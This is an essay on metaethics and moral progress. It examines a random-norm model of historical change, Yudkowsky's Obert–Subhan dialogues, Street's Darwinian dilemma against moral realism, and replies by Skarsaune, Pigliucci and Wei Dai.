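A model invented for this report shows how this works. A society has 100 yes-or-no norms, such as whether people may own slaves or charge interest. In each generation, one randomly chosen norm flips. If *d* norms already differ from today's, the next flip removes a difference with probability *d*/100 and otherwise adds one. The expected number of differences *n* generations away is therefore 50 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

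| Generations back | Norms expected to differ from today's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 32 |
| 100 | 43 |
| 200 | 49 |

In the model, people alive today who judge the past by their own norms see long-term progress. By those norms, their ancestors a hundred generations ago got 43 things wrong, those fifty generations ago got 32 wrong, and those ten generations ago got only 9 wrong. But nothing in the model makes today's norms better than earlier ones, and someone from a hundred generations ago who could watch the same history would see a steady decline.

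The model shows that growing agreement with us is no evidence of progress, because we would see it whether norms improved or changed at random. It does not show that real history was random. If norms changed at random, some would change back, and about 26 of the 100 norms would flip at least twice over 100 generations. Two societies that began with identical norms and never met would differ on about half of them by the end. We can therefore test whether history has a direction by looking for reversals and comparing societies that had little contact.

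The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, proposes a test of this kind. If values move towards the moral truth, societies near it should tend to stay there, and distant ones should drift closer over centuries. If values wander, no position should be hard to leave. A commenter suggested that values might follow a random walk with momentum, in which a trend, once begun, tends to continue. This would look like an arc even though its direction was random. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said this is why comparing cultures may work better than following one over time.

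Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks we already have evidence of objective moral truth. Over the centuries, people in country after country have turned against aggressive war, torture, slavery and the exclusion of women from voting. In 1804 the sitting American vice-president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks, and today no respectable politician would consider duelling. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, Huemer says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, and concludes, "This is not a random walk." He explains the trend by arguing that liberal values are objectively correct and that humanity is slowly discovering this.

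Huemer is probably right that moral change is not a random walk. The abolitions of slavery prove little by themselves, since a country that permits slavery can change only by abolishing it, but very few countries then brought it back for long. His inference from this trend to objective moral truth is much weaker. Countries copy and coerce one another, as Britain did when it pressed others to give up the slave trade, so their changes are not independent evidence. Trade, technology and the need to cooperate with strangers could also push many societies in the same direction, whether or not that direction is good. There have been reversals too. For example, Huemer himself says that someone born in ancient Greece would more likely have accepted homosexuality than someone raised in a strongly Christian or Islamic community today.

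Later in July Yudkowsky put Subhan's challenge to his readers. He pointed out that we don't regard our own morality as the highest possible, and said he could easily imagine a future civilisation that counts chimpanzees as people and condemns us for failing to freeze the ones that died in our care. But he admitted that this does not prove that progress exists. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, answers readers who ask why they should care how future generations will judge them if those generations will simply have different views. His title draws the distinction Obert needs, since a later change isn't necessarily an improvement.

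Subhan has a second reply, which is better than the random path. He says a person could be seen as working towards his "ideal wants", with some of his values governing how he revises the others. A change could then be a real improvement, judged by the person's own standards rather than by anything outside him. For example, someone may not know his favourite pizza topping until he has tasted many.

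This lets people be mistaken about what they want, a possibility several readers thought was missing from the debate. One of them argued that Hitler might have acted very differently if he had known more about the Jews and about what it was like to be in Auschwitz, and had thought better about nationalism. The reader took that as enough to call Hitler wrong, but did not know what to say about genuine psychopaths, who might learn all of this and carry on.

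### What counts as wanting

By the end, Obert suspects that whatever his mind does, Subhan will call it an even more modified "want". He asks why a brain can't compute duties as well as desires. Subhan asks what the difference is, and Obert says that a duty is something you must do whether you want to or not. Subhan finds this incoherent, because he takes it to mean that a brain wants to do something whether it wants to or not. Obert replies that only Subhan's theory makes it incoherent. He is right, because Subhan has replaced "must do" with "wants to do", and they are arguing about whether those are the same.

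Several readers concluded that the dispute was only about the meaning of "want". They said Obert uses the word for whims, while Subhan uses it for whatever a brain finally decides to do. Another reader thought Subhan was plainly wrong. This reader was reading a dry forestry paper while a football game was on, and denied that Subhan could explain the choice by saying the paper was more enjoyable.

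Subhan can fairly be accused of stretching the word "want", and even the wider meaning does not establish his thesis. If a want is whatever moves someone to act, the frightened rescuer does want to hide the Jews. But then the woman who keeps the cash from a lost wallet also does what she wants, and she still thinks it was wrong. Subhan has to identify morality with a particular kind of want, and he never says which kind, beyond its "flavour". He and Obert would also still disagree about a rescuer who lost all desire to help. Obert would say the duty remained, while Subhan would have to say it had gone or base it on what someone else wants.

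Another reader wanted to separate two questions that the dialogue conflates: whether moral sentences are meant to state truths, and whether there are any moral facts. Realists answer yes to both, while expressivists answer no to both and think "murder is wrong" is more like "boo to murder!" The philosopher J. L. Mackie answered yes to the first and no to the second. On his view, called error theory, people who make moral claims are trying to describe something, but the claims are all false.

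Subhan, like Obert, thinks that moral claims state facts and that some of them are true. They disagree about what the facts are. For Subhan, "it is right that I get pie" means that you want me to have some, so it is true whenever you do. His position would be easier to defend if he dropped this translation and kept only the thesis that there is nothing to morality beyond preference. Most of Obert's evidence, such as the indignation, the demand for reasons and the argument about colour, concerns what people mean and how they argue. Mackie could accept all of it and reply that people are arguing about something that does not exist. To defeat Subhan's thesis as well as his translation, Obert has to say what a moral fact is and how anyone could discover one.

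## The case for morality as given, and the answer that followed

Obert has to defend his own view in *Is Morality Given?*, and he is losing for most of the dialogue. Subhan asks what moral facts are made of and where Obert gets them. Obert admits that this is not his strong point. He says he specialises in "plain old morality", and he is surer that murder is wrong than of any theory of wrongness. To exclude cases like shooting Stalin, he specifies that he means stalking a bystander through a dark alley and slitting their throat for fun. Subhan makes four arguments against him.

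### No experiment

Subhan starts by asking how anyone could detect the difference between a universe in which murder is wrong and one in which it is right, a question from *Moral Complexities*. Obert says this is like demanding that a hunter-gatherer explain why the sky is blue. Subhan answers that he is only asking why the hunter-gatherer *believes* the sky is blue. Obert replies that the sky seems blue, just as murder seems wrong.

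This works for the sky because a green sky would look different. An observation E supports a hypothesis H only if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false, that is, if P(E | H) > P(E | not-H). The fact that murder seems wrong is therefore evidence for Obert's position only if murder would have been less likely to seem wrong had it been right, and Obert gives no reason to think it would have been.

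But Subhan's demand for an experiment would also rule out knowledge of arithmetic. We know that 7 is prime, even though no experiment can distinguish a universe where it is prime from one where it isn't, since a universe where it isn't cannot exist. Obert could say that the wrongness of murdering for fun is a necessary truth of the same sort, but he would then need some other way to find such truths. Hanson pointed out in the comments that mathematicians eliminate false ideas by deriving contradictions, and scientists by testing predictions. He said that "we have nothing remotely similar in morals". This is a little too strong, because philosophers do catch people in moral contradictions. But a contradiction only shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, and people who disagree about morality often disagree about which one to give up.

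### The Space Cannibals

Subhan next imagines aliens who evolved from carnivores and were cannibals for most of their history. They think killing is fun, but they have a strong sense of honour and never kill anyone they have promised not to kill. This honour, along with private assassination companies, holds their society together. When they execute someone for driving through a traffic light, they bid for the right to tear out the offender's throat. No fact or argument would convince them that murder is wrong, or that they should modify themselves to see that it is.

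Obert doubts that such creatures are possible. Yudkowsky had defended the possibility in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where he argued that whether an argument persuades depends on the mind that hears it. If a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument, we could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out from under a trapdoor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts.

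Obert grants this for the sake of argument, but still says the aliens are mistaken when they land on Earth and start slitting throats. He guesses that they have "a bad axiom". Subhan asks whether humans might be the ones with the bad axiom. If that is impossible, he says, Obert has admitted that human nature determines morality. If it is possible, he asks how a morality that no human could ever recognise differs from a stone tablet.

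The first half of this dilemma fails. If murder is wrong in the way that 7 is prime, then murder cannot be right, regardless of human nature. Obert asks Subhan why the argument shows that our constitutions determine morality, and Subhan changes the subject to God.

A reader of *Moral Complexities* had objected that one can also build a mind that rejects logic. Paul Gowder, a commenter on the dialogue, similarly asked whether Subhan's argument was an argument for doubting everything, since some possible minds do mathematics and weigh evidence differently. The little grey man can block a proof as easily as a moral argument, so the fact that the Space Cannibals can't be persuaded does not show that there is nothing for them to be wrong about.

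Another reader replied to Gowder that most minds with a different logic would do badly and die out. Someone who wants to live and knows that a drink is poisonous, but concludes that he should drink it, soon dies. The cases do differ, because bad logic tends to frustrate whatever goals a mind has, while the Space Cannibals get everything they want. Their success doesn't prove that they are making no mistake, but if they are making one, they will never discover it by failing to get what they want. The same would be true of us if we were the ones in error.

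In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky replies that we cannot be wrong about all of morality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. People who think that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds do not have false beliefs about beavers, because they aren't thinking about beavers at all. Likewise, if all our beliefs about "right" were false of some property, we would have no reason to think the word referred to it. One commenter objected that we discover what is in our DNA just as we would discover what is on a tablet, so our intuitions are as arbitrary as the inscription.

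### Putting morality in God's place

Subhan argues against basing morality on God with a dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God commands things because they are right, then morality exists apart from God, who is only a good adviser. If God's commands make things right, we can ask why, morally, anyone should follow them. Subhan adds that people who say they were just following God's orders are still responsible, because they decided to follow them. He then tells Obert to substitute "morality" for "God", and says that following any morality written in the universe or in logic would be "Your decision—and your preference."

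Obert replies that this doesn't follow. He may decide to be moral, and his drives may explain that decision, but what he decides to follow need not consist of his preferences. He is right, because people also decide to believe what the evidence supports, and we don't conclude from this that the evidence is a preference.

"Why, morally, should I obey God?" is a real question because being commanded by God and being right are different things. Substituting "morality" for "God" also removes that difference, leaving the question from *The Moral Void* of why a moral verdict should move anyone. Obert has no answer that would move a person who doesn't care, but this is a problem about motivation and doesn't settle whether there are moral facts.

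### A suspicious coincidence

Subhan's fourth and best argument is the coincidence raised in *Moral Complexities*, that an independent morality would approve of the very things natural selection made us love. He says parental love shows its origin so plainly that the ancient Greeks could have used it as evidence for evolution if they had thought of the theory. Obert first suggests that humans may have made mistakes about morality. Subhan answers that if Obert gave up love and happiness, he would lose the moral normality he is so proud of. Obert then suggests that we evolved in line with morality by luck, but soon admits that this isn't very plausible.

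The philosopher Sharon Street had already worked out this argument in detail in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She begins by claiming that natural selection has strongly but indirectly influenced what we value, by giving our ancestors basic tendencies that later shaped their considered judgements. If we had evolved like lions, for example, males might feel that the circumstances called for killing another male's offspring. A realist must then say whether this influence had anything to do with those truths about value.

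If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might land there, but only by luck. Street argues that we can't correct our values by reflecting on them either, because we can only test some value judgements against others, and selection has influenced them all.

The other option is to say that our ancestors evolved to perceive truths about value because doing so helped them survive. Street replies with a simpler explanation. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This also explains why people are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A realist who thinks this inclination is wrong can hardly explain it by saying that our ancestors perceived a truth.

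Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, offers realists a reply. Natural selection led us to value food, sex and our children's welfare largely by making us enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain usually bad, then selection also made these things good for us, and our beliefs about them came out true without anyone having to perceive moral facts. If pleasure is not usually good, then most of our beliefs about value are probably false, but a realist would have had to accept that anyway. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, also explains the match between our beliefs and the moral facts by a "pre-established harmony", though Skarsaune notes that Enoch's version starts from the assumption that survival is good.

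These replies show that our evolved beliefs could match independent moral truths, but they assume a claim about value that evolution would have led us to believe even if it were false. This isn't necessarily fatal, since nobody can defend eyesight without relying on some observations either. But Skarsaune's account gives Obert little help in showing that murder is wrong, because it concerns what is good for the person who has the pleasure, and the Space Cannibals take great pleasure in killing. Anyone who says they are wrong to kill needs another moral truth and another explanation of how we came to know it.

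Dynamically Linked, the commenter who had doubted the reassuring answers to *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, stated the problem in terms of probability. The commenter argued that game theory, evolution and the spread of ideas completely explain why murder seems wrong to us. On this view, the explanation "screens off" any independent moral facts, so once we know it, the fact that murder seems wrong is no further evidence about whether it is wrong. If S is murder's seeming wrong, X the explanation and M the moral fact, then P(S | X and M) = P(S | X and not-M).

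Another commenter, Constant, objected that our evolution and experience also explain why we think 5 is prime, but part of that experience is the difficulty of dividing five things into equal groups, which is hard because 5 is prime. If M helped to bring about X in a similar way, then X is evidence for M. Dynamically Linked conceded that the argument did not rule this out, but thought that X depended only on mathematics and the environment we evolved in. Constant replied that moral truths might be mathematical truths, perhaps about which strategies work well among creatures who must live together. Dynamically Linked asked why, in that case, mathematicians weren't proving theorems about morality.

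Hanson argued that our intuition that right acts are the ones that help societies prosper would be the same even if right acts actually harmed societies.

### The pill and the open question

Obert has one argument that Subhan never answers. A pill that made Obert want to commit murder would change his preferences, but murder would still be wrong. If "right" meant "what I prefer", the pill would make murder right, so "right" must mean something else.

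He also raises Moore's open question, the point that we can sensibly ask whether what people desire is good, and asks what makes it right to follow human preferences. The open question is an unreliable test of whether two things are identical, since people once sensibly asked whether water was H₂O, and it was. The pill is a better test because it gives a case in which what people desire and what is good differ. Subhan complains that Obert is arguing from definitions, but Obert uses moral words as nearly everyone does.

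Obert and Subhan part without agreeing. By the end Obert concedes that preferences are much easier to fit into a universe of quarks, but he still thinks that Subhan's account is an "incomplete reduction" that does not add up to normality, because it loses moral error and moral progress.

### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's own answer, in *The Meaning of Right*, starts with a child on a railway track and a switch that stops the train. If the child should live, we should flip the switch, so we should also pull the string that flips it and press the button that pulls the string. "Should" spreads backwards from outcomes to the acts that cause them. A mind has a plan when "should" meets "could", which spreads forwards from the acts available to us.

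But something has to make the child's survival count as "should". For a simple machine built to save children, "should" would just mean "leads to a child living". For humans, Yudkowsky says, it stands for an enormous computation that checks whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and control their own lives, and much else. The computation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. We use it all the time, but nobody can write it down.

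A property can depend on a computation and still be real. Yudkowsky imagines people whose brains automatically tag any group of objects with the remainder when their number is divided by 5. Seventeen stones would look "2-ish" to them. They would be wrong to think 2-ishness was an extra physical ingredient of the stones, but right that the remainder was 2. It would still be 2 if all these people fell asleep.

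The last step is to specify which computation "right" refers to. Let V(m, a) be the verdict on act a by the standard in mind m. Subhan treats "right" much like a function of both inputs, so the verdict can change when the mind does. Yudkowsky's "right" takes only the act as input and means V(h, a), where h is the human standard we have now. A pill that turns h into a murderous h′ makes V(h′, murder) favourable but doesn't affect V(h, murder). Yudkowsky says the person who took it might well kill people, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

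The table compares this answer with the two views in the dialogues.

| | Right is what the judge wants | Right is independent of all minds | Right is the fixed human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pill make murder right? | Yes, for whoever takes it | No | No |
| Do the Space Cannibals act wrongly? | By our wants, not by theirs | Yes | Yes |
| Are they mistaken about a fact? | No | Yes | No, if their word refers to their own standard |
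| Could humans be wrong about all of morality? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it a coincidence that love is good? | No | Yes, unless evolution tracked the truth | No |

The answer deals with several questions from *Moral Complexities*. Wanting the pie differs from having a right to it because the standard behind "right" is not the same as whatever moves us at the moment. That difference also explains how the woman who keeps the cash from a lost wallet can know she is doing wrong. People can make moral errors because they haven't heard every argument or worked out everything their standard implies. We detect moral facts by seeing what happened, such as whether the child survived, and then working out what the standard says about it. Love can be both good and a product of evolution because evolution also built the standard that approves of love.

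Yudkowsky answers Moore by saying that "right" and "that big function" are two ways of pointing at the same computation. Asking why happiness is good is therefore like asking why 4 = 4, and the question only seems deep because we can't see what the word stands for. This explains why the question feels open, but it doesn't show that he has found the correct function.

### Relativism under another name

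Street had described a move of this kind two years earlier, and didn't count it as realism. In what she calls "rigidifying", our actual attitudes fix what "good" refers to, so the good would have stayed the same even if our attitudes had been different. She objects that other creatures can use their own attitudes in the same way. When we say that killing is wrong and the Space Cannibals say that it isn't, each side uses "wrong" to refer to its own standard, so both statements are true and the two sides don't actually disagree.

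One reply is that Yudkowsky, unlike an ordinary relativist, doesn't have to say that killing is right for the Space Cannibals. In his sense of "wrong", their killings are wrong on their own planet as well as on Earth, and humans have a moral reason to stop them, even though that reason would not move the aliens.

But a Space Cannibal could write *The Meaning of Right* too. He could explain that killing is good, and that a pill that made him squeamish would not change that. His standard passes the pill test as well as ours does, so passing it cannot show that a standard has authority over minds that don't share it. Yudkowsky accepts this. He tells readers who hoped for a source of morality outside humanity that he can't give it back, and asks what good it would do them. Street seems to be right about how to classify the view. It keeps nearly everything that realists say about murder, but not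 the claim that someone who disagrees with us completely is mistaken.

According to the LessWrong page *Metaethics*, Yudkowsky worried that the series had failed to convey its central point, and he later tried again. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he argued that no change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies, so rightness must be "logic all the way down". Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, thought this largely correct, but objected that logic needs axioms. In his view, the axiom that conscious life is better than paperclips comes from the biology of social animals like us, and can't be derived from logic or physics. A commenter replied that the two disagree less than Pigliucci thinks, because Yudkowsky can say that biology explains why we care about this standard and not another. I think the commenter is right, but the reply doesn't answer Street's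 objection, since the biology of the Space Cannibals explains their standard equally well.

### If human values do not cohere

So far "our" standard has meant the standard of humans in general, but Yudkowsky also defines rightness by the arguments that would move *him*. He expects people's standards to overlap a good deal because human minds are built alike, and he says two people who disagree may come much closer if they learn all the facts and have a million years to think. He admits that they may not, in which case they are in the same position as the humans and the Space Cannibals.

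A single person could have the same problem. Suppose someone would become an egalitarian if she heard the case for equality before the case for liberty, and a libertarian if she heard them in the opposite order. Her present values then don't settle which view is right by her standard. Yudkowsky says our values approximate an ideal morality only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". If the extrapolation isn't coherent at all, "right" refers to nothing. Yet people in that position would still argue about what is right, and would seem to mean something by the word.

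A related problem is what counts as an argument, since a hypnotist's speech might sway someone as effectively as the pill. Yudkowsky says the standard itself determines this, but that helps only if the standard is definite enough to rule out the hypnotist's speech while still allowing the philosopher's.

Wei Dai doubted that moral reasoning has that kind of structure. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, a response to *By Which It May Be Judged*, Dai argued that once we verify a proof in a consistent system of logic, we needn't worry about a proof of the opposite, whereas people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. Pigliucci replied that logic also covers inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects proof, and that people deny well-established empirical facts too. This reply answers the claim that moral reasoning isn't logical, but doesn't show that moral reasoning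 would lead everyone, or even one person, to a single set of conclusions.

LessWrong users still discuss these questions, and posts from May 2026 link to both *Is Morality Given?* and *The Meaning of Right*. A commenter on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* thought an easy solution that everyone would accept was unlikely, because people had already put so much effort into the subject.

The best reply to the worry about coherence is that a standard can be definite in some cases and not in others. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly applies to a man with no hair. If the imagined egalitarian or libertarian would condemn the murder in the alley whatever order she heard the arguments in, then that murder is wrong by her standard, even if the standard doesn't settle how much to tax the rich. Obert would keep his favourite example, but he would have to give up the assumption that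 every moral question has an answer.
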